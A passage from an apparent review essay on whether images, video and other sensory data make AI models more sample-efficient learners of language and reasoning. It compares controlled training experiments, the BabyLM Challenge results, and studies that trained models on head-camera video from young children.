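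These results also bear on the idea that brains simply learn more from each example. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* that babies under one already expect hidden objects to go on existing. By LeCun's count of waking hours, they have had at most 4,000 hours to learn this. V-JEPA 2 trained on 1.73 million hours of video, over 400 times as much, and does little better than guessing on IntPhys 2. The comparison is loose, since tests for babies are simpler and babies may be born expecting objects to persist. Still, it suggests that models learn inefficiently from video too, and that video alone wouldn't close the gap.

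Changing the kind of video doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Su and colleagues trained a V-JEPA model on 472 hours of video from cameras worn on the heads of three small children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2, against 52% for V-JEPA 2 in the same comparison. The researchers suspect that models also need data on how the child was moving, which video alone doesn't record.

Other sensory data has helped a little. In *Time-JEPA* (2026), adding physical time series, which are measurements taken over time, raised a video model's score on GRASP from 55.6% to 57.8%. It is harder to tell whether sound helps. Villar-Corrales and colleagues made IntPhys-X, a test of matching sounds to sights, for example by telling two drum strikes from three. On the simpler tasks, their audiovisual JEPA averaged 65.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%, while people scored about 95%. In a harder task, sounds indicate how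 three cups move, and the model has to work out which one ends up hiding a ball. No model beat chance, while people scored 84%.

### How much perceptual knowledge text contains

Others object, as Fridman did to LeCun, that a model can piece together from text much of what the senses would teach. Xie and Alanwar describe several such replies to Harnad. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, for instance, argue that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, and that a model can learn these relations from text. Xie and Alanwar take a middle position. They think a model can learn from text which things are similar and how ideas combine, but has to infer from neighbouring words what a person can see directly.

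Researchers have found some of this structure in language models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites two examples. Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models recover part of the way people perceive colours, using only text. Gurnee and Tegmark later used probes to read locations in space and time from language models' internal numbers. Such probes would probably fail on a model that had learned only which words tend to go together. But models can learn where places are from text more easily than what a face looks like, because people write down distances and directions.

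In 2024 Huh and colleagues went further and suggested that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same representation of the world. Their evidence was that vision and language models agree more about which things are similar as the models get larger. If a vision model places photographs of cats nearer to dogs than to lorries, a good language model tends to arrange their descriptions the same way. Their explanation was that pictures and text both record the same world, so a model that fits either well enough ends up with much the same structure.

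One reply is that this applies only to what pictures and text share. A description of a cat on a mat leaves out exactly how the cat is lying, and agreement about descriptions can't supply that detail. Another is that models can agree with each other without agreeing with people. Chlapanis and colleagues asked 21 language models to list what came to mind for 293 abstract words such as "justice", and sorted the answers into types, including sensory experience, emotion and word association. No model's pattern of answers correlated above 0.38 with the human pattern, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. The models were much more like each other than like people, possibly because they had learned from overlapping text.

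Those models contained more information about experience than their lists suggested. When Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly 751 nouns relate to colour, touch, emotion and other dimensions, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, where the maximum possible was about 0.87. The correlations were weakest for sensory dimensions. Many of the leading models in the study also accept images, so the high scores don't show what text alone can teach. The gap in the free lists remained even for multimodal models.

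Even if representations do converge, sensory data could still matter for sample efficiency. If pictures and text lead to the same structure, a model can in principle learn it from text alone, but a child could also learn it by looking and would then need fewer words.

### Vision-language models and their text-only partners

A more direct approach is to compare a language model with a version of it that has also learned from images. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, using 1,400 text-only multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. One asks whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and another asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn.

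In four pairs of models, the version with images scored 1.6 to 3.4 points higher, with an average gain of 2.3. The best model overall scored 69%, compared with 86% for people. Questions about vision, where images should have helped most, were the hardest for nearly every model. A second test measured whether models represented a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". BERT, an early text-only model, scored highest at 72%, while VisualBERT, which adds images to BERT, scored 64%.

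These comparisons don't isolate the effect of images, because the two models in each pair differ in other ways too. Developers usually make a vision-language model by training a finished text model further on conversations and captioned pictures. That adds more text and more practice at answering questions, either of which could raise the score. The extra training can also damage what the model learned from text, which may have happened to VisualBERT. The gap also depends on which text model is used for comparison. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.6 points higher than the plain version of Qwen2-7B and 3.2 points higher than the version trained to follow instructions. The larger figure is probably fairer, since Qwen2-VL-7B was also trained to follow instructions.

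The images were a poor substitute for a child's sensory experience. They were mostly still photographs with captions, and the model was trained on them only after it had learned from a huge amount of text. By then, it had probably learned most of what a caption could teach. Sight seems more likely to help a learner that has heard few words. To test that, researchers have to train models from scratch on the same text, with and without images.

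## Do images and video help large models learn language and reasoning?

Several groups ran such experiments in 2026, each using tens or hundreds of billions of text tokens. At that scale, images and video hardly affect how well a model predicts text, though they seem to help a little with reasoning about space. Text improves a model's understanding of images more than images improve its understanding of text.

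### Training with the pictures blanked out

The cleanest of these experiments is in *More Than Seeing*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong. They trained six pairs of models from scratch, with 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. (These are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, the active ones, on any one token.) Every model learned from 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of web documents with images, counting both words and image patches. One model in each pair received the images. The other received the same blank placeholder, called padding, in place of every image patch.

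With padding, both models read the same words in the same order and use the same amount of computing, so only the content of the pictures differs. If the researchers had instead left out the documents with images, the second model would also have missed the words in them, and nobody could have told whether pictures or words made the difference. Yang and colleagues compared vision-language models with text-only partners that differed from them in much more than the pictures.

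The images made almost no difference to the models' loss on plain text. Depending on the model's size and how long it had trained, the loss with padding ranged from 0.095% lower to 0.128% higher than with images, and averaged 0.006% lower. The largest models also scored about the same on 15 general tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and common sense, averaging 46.3% with images and 45.8% without.

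The pictures did help the model predict the words that came with them. On those words, the loss was 3.35% higher with padding than with pictures at the smallest computing budget, and 8.09% higher at the largest, which was 24 times as big. But a picture of a brown dog on a beach naturally makes the caption "a brown dog on a beach" easier to predict, so this result doesn't show that the model learned anything it can use without a picture.

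Wu and colleagues looked for such learning with 15 text-only tests of spatial reasoning. One test uses a written description of a maze. In another, the model must work out which object a series of moves leads to, and in a third it must list the steps needed to build a tower of blocks. The table shows the average scores.

| Active parameters | With images | With padding | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
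| 71 million | 15.41% | 15.10% | 0.31 |
| 128 million | 24.28% | 20.66% | 3.62 |
| 340 million | 25.01% | 25.03% | −0.02 |
| 590 million | 28.13% | 26.97% | 1.16 |
| 874 million | 30.27% | 29.05% | 1.22 |
| 3 billion | 44.25% | 39.87% | 4.38 |

The gap of 4.38 points at the largest size probably overstates the benefit. Wu and colleagues tested that pair after every 25 billion tokens, and the gap averaged 1.9 points over all 13 tests. The model with padding was very slightly ahead in three of them. Each model was also trained only once, so we can't tell how much the scores would change with different random starting values. Still, the model with images led in the other ten tests and at nearly every size, so a small benefit seems likely.

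Planning benefited most, by an average of 5.2 points over the training of the largest pair, followed by navigation at 3.0 and locating objects at 2.9. There was no lasting gain in geometry, simple spatial relations or physical common sense, such as choosing the better way to do a household job. The last result is some evidence against LeCun's argument, because he says this is what people leave out of text. But the visual data consisted of still images from the web, and video might teach more physical common sense.

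In one planning problem, the model had to stack ten blocks in a given order. The largest model with images got all 18 steps right in each of four attempts, while the one with padding failed every time, in one case stopping after three blocks. Over the whole test, though, the model with images broke the rules in 882 answers, against 427 for the one with padding. Many of these mistakes were attempts to pick up a block that had another on top of it. The images seem to have helped the model keep track of the tower it was meant to build, but not to learn that the top block has to come off first, as anyone who has played with blocks knows.

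These scores also give a rough measure of sample efficiency. After 300 billion tokens, the largest model with padding scored 36.2%. The model with images scored higher than that in every test from 250 billion tokens on. So the images reduced the data needed by about a sixth, while models learn from at least tens of thousands of times as many words as people do.

The spatial results do show that an ability can improve without a noticeable change in average loss. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on spatial reasoning, and that pictures reduce the loss on those tokens from 2 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.001, or 0.05% if it started at about 2. That change would be hard to notice among the small differences that Wu and colleagues found. Pictures could therefore help with other rare skills that nobody has tested.

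The models were also trained to predict only text, so they could learn from pictures only what helped them predict words. Training of this kind doesn't test LeCun's proposal that a model would learn more by predicting what it sees.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), shows why the padding matters. It kept the 250 billion tokens of plain text and added between 0 and 75 billion tokens of documents with images. The largest model averaged 46.0% on text tests when trained with the most image data, and 44.8% when trained on text alone. On a spatial test given in words, the scores were 41.4% and 36.0%. But the text-only model had scored 40.3% on that test 25 billion tokens earlier in training, so most of the gap could be noise.

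The July paper also estimates how much plain text the extra documents can replace. With the largest share of image documents, a model could reach a given loss on plain text with about 10% less computing on plain text, although its total computing rose by about 17%. The saving probably came from the words in the added documents rather than the pictures, because replacing the pictures with padding in the later experiment made no difference to this loss.

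### A century of video

Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), including LeCun himself, came closer to testing his idea in *Beyond Language Modeling*. At Meta and New York University, they trained models from scratch to predict text one token at a time and pictures by diffusion.

Researchers trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text, and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of other data. One of these others received uncaptioned video at one frame a second. It predicted unseen web pages slightly better than the text-only model did, but a less familiar collection of notes slightly worse.

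If a frame takes 256 tokens, the 520 billion tokens of video come to about 2 billion frames, or 560,000 hours at one frame a second. That is 35 times the 16,000 waking hours that LeCun counts for a four-year-old, and nearly a century of waking life for an adult. Some clips may have appeared more than once, and one frame a second leaves out most movement, but a shortage of video still seems unlikely to explain the small effect.

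A model that received captioned images instead of video did worst on both kinds of text. Tong and colleagues suspect that the captions caused this rather than the pictures, because captions are unlike the web pages that make up the rest of the training text. They compared three sets of captions, and the set closest to ordinary web text did the least harm. Two other results also fit this explanation. Video without captions gave a good result, and in the padding experiment, both models read the same captions and did equally well on plain text.

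Tong and colleagues also compared text-only models with multimodal ones over a range of computing budgets. At the largest budget, the multimodal model's perplexity on web text was 13.3, against 13.6 for the text-only model. When they repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, the multimodal one was slightly worse, at 12.3 against 12.0. Adding pictures seems to have very little effect on a model's command of text.

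General video was much more useful for learning a new visual skill. In the navigation experiment, the model is given four frames from a robot's camera and an action written as text, and predicts what the camera will show next. To plan a route, a program tries many series of actions and ranks them by how closely the last predicted view matches a picture of the goal. Tong and colleagues kept the total training data at 200 billion tokens and varied the share that was navigation data. With a 1% share, or 2 billion tokens, the model did nearly as well as with much larger shares. In a separate test, 50 billion tokens of navigation data plus 50 billion of general video gave better results than 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone.

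This resembles a teenager learning to drive in 20 hours after years of looking at roads. A model with plenty of general experience can need much less data to learn one more skill. But only that last step takes less data. At 256 tokens a frame, 2 billion tokens are still about 8 million frames, and the model also needed the other 198 billion tokens.

By default, a ready-made encoder called SigLIP 2 turns each picture into a set of numbers before it reaches these models. Its developers trained it on pictures paired with text, so language had already shaped the models' visual input before their own training began. This makes the navigation result weaker evidence of learning from sight alone. It matters less for the results on text, because Tong and colleagues also tried raw pixels and several other encoders, and perplexity was about the same with all of them, though raw pixels did slightly better.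 Wu and colleagues used no ready-made encoder.

Training on video without captions is still unusual. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that current multimodal models use video mainly through text, by pairing selected frames with captions or questions and answers. The paper instead proposes further training a finished language model on raw web video by having it predict the next visual token. Such video is closer to a child's experience than captioned photographs are, but it consists of separate clips that other people chose to film. A child's visual experience is continuous, and someone nearby is usually talking about what the child sees.

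### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and the University of Oxford measured how much text helps models with visual tasks and how much visual data helps them with language. They trained every model on 50 billion tokens of visual data and between 0 and 200 billion tokens of text. Models trained on more text were better at answering questions about images and at generating them, including models that worked from raw pixels. In the reverse experiment, adding captioned images to 50 billion tokens of text slightly lowered scores on language tests, and adding practice at generating images made no clear difference.

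Part of this asymmetry comes from the tests. Questions about images are in words, and many require reading or general knowledge, so a model with better language has an advantage even if its vision is no better. But training on text also improved image generation that used no written prompt, which the design of the tests doesn't explain. The researchers see that as support for Huh and colleagues' idea that training on text and training on pictures lead to similar representations of the world.

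Other results from the same paper make this explanation less certain. Pairing pictures with meaningless text, in which each "word" was a single letter repeated a few times, helped image generation more than pairing them with real web pages. Pairing real text with pictures of a single plain colour lowered the perplexity on text by 0.21, whereas real photographs raised it by 0.08 and video by 0.05. A plain coloured square contains no knowledge about the world, so a small improvement in loss can't by itself show that knowledge has passed from pictures to text. The researchers think that training on a second kind of data helps the model in some general way, but that complex data also uses up capacity the model needs for the first kind.

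The design of the model also affects this balance. With plain pictures and the repeated letters, a model that used all its parameters for both kinds of data did worse on text than a text-only model. A model with partly separate parameters did better than the text-only model, and one with completely separate parameters did about as well as it. Other designs might gain more from images, but the gains so far are small.

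A further experiment tested whether visual data can stand in for text by varying the mixture within a fixed total of a trillion tokens. The model averaged 41.9% on language tests with 10% text, 46.6% with 50% and 48.1% with 90%. The score would have stayed the same if a visual token were as good as a text token for learning language. The best overall mixture was 70% text, 25% captioned images and 5% image generation. In larger models trained on two trillion tokens, this mixture beat one with 50% text both on language and on questions about images.

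The researchers trained models on language, image understanding and image generation in all six possible orders. Training on all three at once gave better visual results than any of the six, largely because the models trained in stages forgot what they had learned earlier. Repeating some of the earlier data helped only a little. Babies see for months before they understand much speech, and they don't lose their sight while learning to talk, so this is probably better evidence about how models forget than about the best order for children.

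The longer a model trained on text alone before images were added, the less it later attended to images and the worse its visual skills became. The researchers call this "vision laziness". Because images are usually added late, it may partly explain why they brought such small gains to the vision-language models that Yang and colleagues tested. But even when images were added early, the benefits were mainly visual, so late training doesn't explain why images do so little for text.

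The same paper gives evidence that models generalise narrowly from what they see. The researchers trained models on computer-generated scenes of simple objects, both to answer questions about the scenes and to draw them. They then removed one concept, such as the colour yellow, from one of the two tasks. A model trained on yellow only in questions couldn't draw yellow objects, and one trained on yellow only in drawing couldn't answer questions about them. Size, number and position carried over to some extent from questions to drawing, but hardly at all from drawing to questions.

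Learning to draw a colour did not enable the models to answer questions about it, but they then learned to do so faster than models that had never been trained on it. A person who can recognise yellow can pick out a yellow crayon without separate lessons. If models need new examples of a concept for each way of using it, they will need more data, whether or not the data includes images. This favours the explanation that brains get more from each example, although the models were small and the scenes artificial.

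### Pictures of pages

*Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) seems to show a much larger benefit from visual data. The study compared two versions of each model, trained on the same collection of scientific documents. One version trained on text that a program had extracted from the pages. The other trained on images of the pages, learning to predict a representation of each image patch from the patches before it. Both versions also trained on the same additional text.

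The models trained on page images did better on text-only tests than those trained on the extracted text. Qwen 3.5 scored 77.8% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, before either kind of training. Its score rose to 79.3% after training on images and fell slightly, to 76.2%, after training on extracted text. The documents took 20 billion tokens as images, compared with 80 billion as text.

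Both versions contain the same documents, so this is not a fourfold gain in sample efficiency. An image token covers more of the page than a text token does. The images add whatever the extraction loses, such as diagrams and the layout of equations and tables. As expected, the two forms did equally well on material that was mostly text, and the images had their biggest advantage where there were many figures and tables.

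This method is a better way to read scientific papers, and it could be valuable. But it is weak evidence about the kind of sight that matters for children, because the images are full of writing, the encoder that processed them was ready-made, and the models had already learned language from an enormous amount of text. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the method would work with ordinary photographs or video.

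### Why vision needs more data as models grow

Seeing may also require more data than reading. To compare the two, Tong and colleagues worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more data. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about *C* = 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a given *C*, a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. The compute-optimal division is the one with the lowest loss. They trained models of many sizes at several budgets, found the best size for each budget, and fitted these relations:

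language: *N* grows as *C*^0.47 and *D* grows as *C*^0.53

vision: *N* grows as *C*^0.37 and *D* grows as *C*^0.63

The two exponents in each line add up to 1 because *N* times *D* has to grow in proportion to *C*. Extra computing should be split almost equally between model size and data for language, but more of it should go into data for vision.

We can also express the best amount of data in terms of *N* instead of *C*. If *N* grows as *C*^0.47 for text, then *C* grows as *N*^(1/0.47), and the best amount of text grows as *N*^(0.53/0.47), or about *N*^1.13. For vision, the best amount grows as *N*^(0.63/0.37), or about *N*^1.70. The ratio of visual data to text therefore grows as *N*^(1.70 − 1.13) = *N*^0.57. Compared with its value at 1 billion parameters, the ratio is about 14 times as high at 100 billion (100^0.57) and 51 times as high at 1 trillion (1,000^0.57).

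The ratio rises 14-fold, but the amounts themselves rise much more. The table lists the amounts for both of Tong and colleagues' model types, along with the estimates from Wu and colleagues' July paper for their largest share of image data.

| Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters | Text needed | Image data needed | Rise in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, ordinary models | 180 times as much | 2,500 times as much | 14-fold |
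| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 750 times as much | 3,600 times as much | 5-fold |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 12 times as much | 16 times as much | 1.4-fold |

The estimates in the three rows differ widely, partly because Wu and colleagues measured how well a model predicts the words in documents with images, while Tong and colleagues measured how well it predicts images. That can't explain the difference for plain text, where the estimates range from 12 to 750 times as much. Small differences in an exponent lead to very different estimates when we extrapolate over a factor of 100, and both groups fitted their relations to models much smaller than those at the end of that range. The finding that image data grows faster than text is more believable than the size of the gap, since it holds in all three rows.

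A steeper exponent describes how quickly the best training set grows with the model, not how much data a learner needs for a given skill, so it doesn't show that pictures are a bad way to learn. Tong and colleagues' vision loss also includes errors in predicting details of a picture that a child could safely ignore. But the result does make it less likely that adding visual input alone would make a model sample-efficient, because learning to predict images itself takes a lot of data.

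All these experiments could still understate the value of sight, because their models were trained on far more text than a child hears. When the Meta and Oxford researchers tested whether adding images helps with language, they gave every model 50 billion tokens of text, about 375 times the 100 million words that a twelve-year-old has heard. Wu and colleagues' models had nearly 1,900 times as much text as the child. If sight mainly helps learners who have heard few words, its benefit would hardly show in models trained on this much text.

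## What do models learn from a child's share of words and video?

A model that reads only as many words as a child hears can learn a good deal of English grammar, but it learns very little about how the world works. If children need few words because they can see, pictures should help a model most at this scale. Competitions haven't shown this benefit, but they have tested for it poorly. Video from cameras worn on toddlers' heads has been more informative, because models have learned some of a child's first nouns from it.

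### The BabyLM Challenge

The BabyLM Challenge's main tracks limit training text to 100 million words (Strict) or 10 million words (Strict-Small). The organisers supply a collection of text for each, though entrants may put together their own. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that the larger collection has about 29 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's stories, 20 million from film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English, with the rest from adult conversation.

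Since 2025, the total amount a model may read, counting repeats, has also been limited to about ten passes through the text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the limit was added because children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, and because the 2024 results had favoured teams with more computing power.

Every entry takes several tests, including BLiMP, the test of grammatical and ungrammatical sentence pairs. EWoK tests everyday knowledge by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to a plausible continuation of a situation than to an implausible one. GLUE tests understanding with tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the model gets extra training on each task first. Other tests measure how much a model resembles people, such as whether the words it gives a low probability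 are the ones that slow human readers down.

### Grammar and world knowledge

In 2025, some models trained on 100 million words did about as well on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that Meta had trained on trillions of tokens. The same models scored below both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks.

Models in the 2026 competition learned grammar from even less. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading Strict-Small models as of 8 September. These models trained on 10 million words of text and were allowed about ten passes through it, or about 100 million words in total. They scored between 67% and 73% on BLiMP. Pythia-160M scored 44% after training on a similar total, and needed 3.2 billion words to reach 72%. The comparison is rough because the competition uses a filtered version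 of BLiMP, but it suggests that better training can cut the total text needed for this level of grammar by a factor of about 30, and the distinct text by a factor of about 300.

The same ten models did badly on tests that required following a situation or knowing about the world. In one test, they read about objects moving between boxes and had to say what a box now contained. They scored between 17% and 29%, and guessing would give 20% in the 2025 version, which has five answer choices. On GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical actions, they scored between 36% and 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. Ten times as much text helps only a little with such knowledge. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports 59.5% on EWoK, where guessing gives 50%. That was the best score in the Strict track at the time.

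We would expect this pattern if children learned grammar from speech and most other things from their senses, but also if the senses played no part. Nearly every sentence illustrates the rules of grammar, whereas any particular fact about cups or drawers comes up rarely, so a learner with little text will probably learn grammar first.

Small models also lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which makes large models look sample-efficient. The organisers had hoped to use it in place of the extra training for GLUE, but found that models of this size couldn't do it reliably. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the parts of a network responsible for in-context learning formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Even the lower figure is about 1.9 billion words, nearly five times what a twenty-year-old who reads a great deal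 has encountered. Models therefore seem to need more than a lifetime of text before they can learn a task from a few examples.

### Which methods helped

The most popular method in 2025 was curriculum learning, which usually means giving a model easier material first. The best results came from changing the model's design or what it had to predict.

GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Its best-balanced version averaged 62.7 on the language tests, compared with 55.4 for a plain GPT-2 of about the same size trained on the same 100 million words. Gains since then have been small. No Strict entry in 2025 beat GPT-BERT, and the Strict-Small winner on language tests, which hid the words the model was worst at predicting, scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best GPT-BERT. None of these gains can come from richer data, so models trained the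 ordinary way must miss some of what they could learn from the text.

Qiushi Engine, an AI system from Zhejiang University, did the research behind the leading Strict-Small model of September 2026. It read the literature, designed methods, ran the experiments and analysed the results. It condensed passages to make room for more material. Later it hid more of the words near a missing word, so that the model had to look further back for clues. The model scored 42.25 overall, ahead of 41.80 for the best entry from another team, though the later changes contributed only 0.23 points.

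Frank suggested that children might learn faster because adults respond to what they say. The 2025 competition included a similar kind of feedback in its Interaction track, where a model could learn from a teacher model's responses. In the winning entry, the student continued stories and a Llama model graded them for coherence, readability and creativity. The student scored 37.6 overall, slightly above the organisers' own teacher-based model (37.3) but well below GPT-BERT (43.5). Grading stories is very different from naming the toy a baby is holding, so this is weak evidence about children. Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the teacher had learned from trillions of words.

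### The trouble with the image track

Entrants in the image track could use 100 million words and any images they liked. The organisers supplied 50 million words of ordinary text and 50 million words of captions for 2.9 million images. No entry in 2024 beat the organisers' models. The only entry in 2025, BitMar, scored 19.9, while the organisers' best model scored 31.1.

Both models had images, so the difference between them can't show whether images help. BitMar was also designed to run on small devices, which isn't the best way to get a high score. A more useful comparison is between the organisers' image models and text-only models that had the same word limit.

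| Model (2025) | Images | Language tests | Likeness to people | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (best overall version) | no | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |
| GPT-2 | no | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| Git | yes | 54.7 | 7.6 | 31.1 |
| Flamingo | yes | 55.8 | 4.1 | 29.9 |
| BitMar | yes | 49.0 | −9.3 | 19.9 |

GIT and Flamingo did about as well as GPT-2 on the language tests. They scored lower overall almost entirely because of the tests that measure how closely models resemble people. GPT-BERT did much better than both, but it learns in a different way, and the organisers didn't train a version of it with images.

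Even the comparison with GPT-2 is unfair to images, because a model with images had only half as many words of conversation and stories to learn from. Captions replaced the rest, and they are a poor substitute. The organisers also supplied each picture as a fixed set of numbers from a ready-made encoder, so the language model couldn't change that encoding. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have limited the entries' performance. They gave an award to a paper by Ganescu and colleagues, whose model adjusts how much it uses the picture for each word. That model beat the organisers' image models, so the poor record of the competition entries partly reflects how few teams tried.

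In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the damage came from the captions. They trained some models on 100 million words of ordinary text, and others on 50 million words of text plus 50 million words of captions with images. The mix of text and captions lowered the average BLiMP score from 75.2% to 71.4%.

To test whether the models needed more processing to combine words with pictures, they built a looped model, which runs its input through the same layers four times. Adding images and captions lowered its score by almost the same amount, from 76.2% to 72.3%. But when they trained the looped model on the captions without the images, it scored only about 70.5%. The drop therefore came from the change in the text and the way it was presented, and the images, if anything, raised the score by 1.9 points. That gain is very uncertain, because there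 were only three training runs per condition. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 5.4.

The text had changed in other ways besides the added captions. Hotta and colleagues kept the first 50 million words of the collection in its stored order, which left out all the film subtitles and the encyclopedia. More than half of the words they kept were speech to children. As in the padding experiment with larger models, we can learn the effect of pictures only by comparing models trained on the same words.

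Grammar tests are also poorly suited to detecting a benefit from sight, because knowing what a dog looks like doesn't help a model judge whether "the dogs barks" is correct. Tests of world knowledge would be more suitable, but nobody seems to have used them to run the same comparison with a child's amount of text.

The organisers dropped the image and interaction tracks for 2026 because both had few entries and neither produced better results. Entrants in the main tracks may still use images or a teacher. The BabyVLM Challenge, a competition for small vision-language models, is due to begin at the NeurIPS 2026 conference, according to NeurIPS's *The BabyVLM Workshop* (2026).

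### Sixty-one hours of one childhood

Captioned web images only loosely resemble what a child sees. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used video from a boy who wore a head camera for about two hours a week. He was one of three small children followed in the SAYCam collection. The researchers used 61 hours of video from when he was 6 to 25 months old, containing 600,000 still frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances. They estimated that this covered about 1% of his waking hours in that period and 1% or 2% of the words he heard.

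Their model, CVCL, has one network for frames and another for words. The vision network first learned from the child's video alone, using a self-supervised method. Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake had worked on learning of this kind from the same sort of recordings, without building in any knowledge of objects. CVCL then learned which words go with which frames. Each network turns its input into a list of numbers, and training makes the lists more similar when a frame and an utterance occurred together, and less similar when they didn't. For one frame, the loss is

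loss = −ln( exp(*s*/τ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ) ),

where *s* is the frame's similarity to its own utterance, the sum runs over all the utterances in the batch, and τ is a small constant. The fraction works like a probability. Suppose there are only two utterances, with similarities of 0.5 for the right one and 0.4 for the wrong one, and τ is 0.07. The right utterance gets a probability of 0.81, and the loss is 0.21. A second loss does the same in reverse, matching each utterance to its frame.

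This method needs no labels and no rules about what words can mean. It has to work despite a lot of irrelevant speech, because parents often talk about things that aren't in view.

Vong and colleagues tested the model by giving it a word and four pictures and checking whether it chose the picture that matched. The first test used 22 words, such as "ball", "crib" and "stairs", with frames from the child's own recordings. A second test used 64 kinds of object photographed against a white background. The table compares CVCL with two deliberately weakened versions and with CLIP, a similar model that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web.

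| Model | 22 words, frames from the child's video | 64 words, objects on white |
|---|---|---|
| CVCL | 61.6% | 34.7% |
| CVCL, utterances shuffled | 26.7% | 25.6% |
| CVCL, untrained vision network | 38.0% | 23.4% |
| CLIP | 66.7% | 99.4% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

CVCL learned almost nothing when trained with the utterances shuffled among the frames, so its success depended on words and sights occurring together. It came close to CLIP on the child's own video, but this is less impressive than it sounds, because CLIP did poorly there on ambiguous words such as "floor" and was nearly perfect on the clear photographs, where CVCL struggled.

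We can use these scores to make a rough estimate of how many words a model knows. If it knows a share *k* of the words perfectly and guesses the rest, it scores *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. A score of 61.6% gives a *k* of 0.49, or about 11 of the 22 words. A score of 34.7% corresponds to about 8 of the 64.

A child of 18 to 24 months understands about 300 words. Between 6 and 25 months, a child is awake for roughly 7,000 hours, so it learns about one word every 23 hours. The model learned its 11 words from 61 hours, or one every 5 or 6 hours. This doesn't make the model a better learner than the child, because the test used words that the child often both heard and saw, the model went through its data many times, and it often failed to recognise the same things in a plain photograph. But these rates don't show the enormous gap that appears when we compare lifetime totals of words.

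Vong and colleagues estimate that ten to a hundred natural examples are enough to learn many of these words. They also trained a simple program to label frames using the vision network's output, and calculated that one labelled frame was worth at least seven ordinary pairs of frame and utterance. With thousands of labelled frames, the program scored 81.6% on the 22 words. So the vision network had already learned to tell most of these things apart from the child's video, and much of the remaining difficulty was in working out what the speaker meant.

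For example, the child's parents mostly used the word "hand" while he was playing with sand, and the model came to associate the word with sand. A child can work out the right meaning in ways the model can't, such as by noticing where a parent is pointing or feeling someone take hold of their hand.

In Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, Lake concludes that "today's models don't need as much input as they're getting" to generalise. He is right about a handful of nouns, but today's models are expected to do much more than match nouns to pictures, and the experiment doesn't show how much data the rest requires. Eva Portelance, a computational linguist, points out in the same article that children also begin to learn verbs, sentence structure and abstract ideas from their own experience. The words that the model learned easily also weren't the ones children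 tend to learn first.

### Three children instead of one

One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. Vong and Lake (2026), in *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning*, repeated the experiment with all three SAYCam children, using software to transcribe about 500 hours of video. On a new test of 41 words, again with four pictures per question, the best model for each child scored 51%, 49% and 43% on new frames from the same child's video. The models did worse on another child's video but still beat chance. On pictures of objects against a white background, they scored about 37%, 28% and 30%, in the same order.

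The method therefore works for more than one child, though what a model learns is tied quite closely to a particular home. More data from the same home didn't help much. Adding the rest of the first child's recordings gave the model about three and a half times as much data and raised its score on the original 22 words from 56.9% to 63.2%. The small gain may partly be a fault of the test, since CLIP scored only 66.7% on it.

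Vong and Lake think the models' scores differ because some parents talked about what was in view more often than others. In the recordings behind the lowest score, the parents often discussed something unrelated. The first child's data had 9,320 frames that closely matched what someone was saying, as measured by CLIP, while the others had 3,514 and 3,223. The number of matching frames may well matter, but it can't fully explain the scores, because the last two counts are nearly equal and those models scored 49% and 43%.

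These experiments can't show whether sight reduces the number of words a child needs, because they test models on choosing between pictures, which a text-only model can't do. To find out, researchers need to train models on the same utterances with and without the video, then test both in words alone. Zhuang and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 with captioned images. The images helped models learn word meanings when there was little text, but the benefit largely disappeared as the amount of text grew. This is consistent with the idea that sight helps most early in language learning, and with the results from larger models, where pictures made almost no difference to language skills.

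### What twenty families said at home

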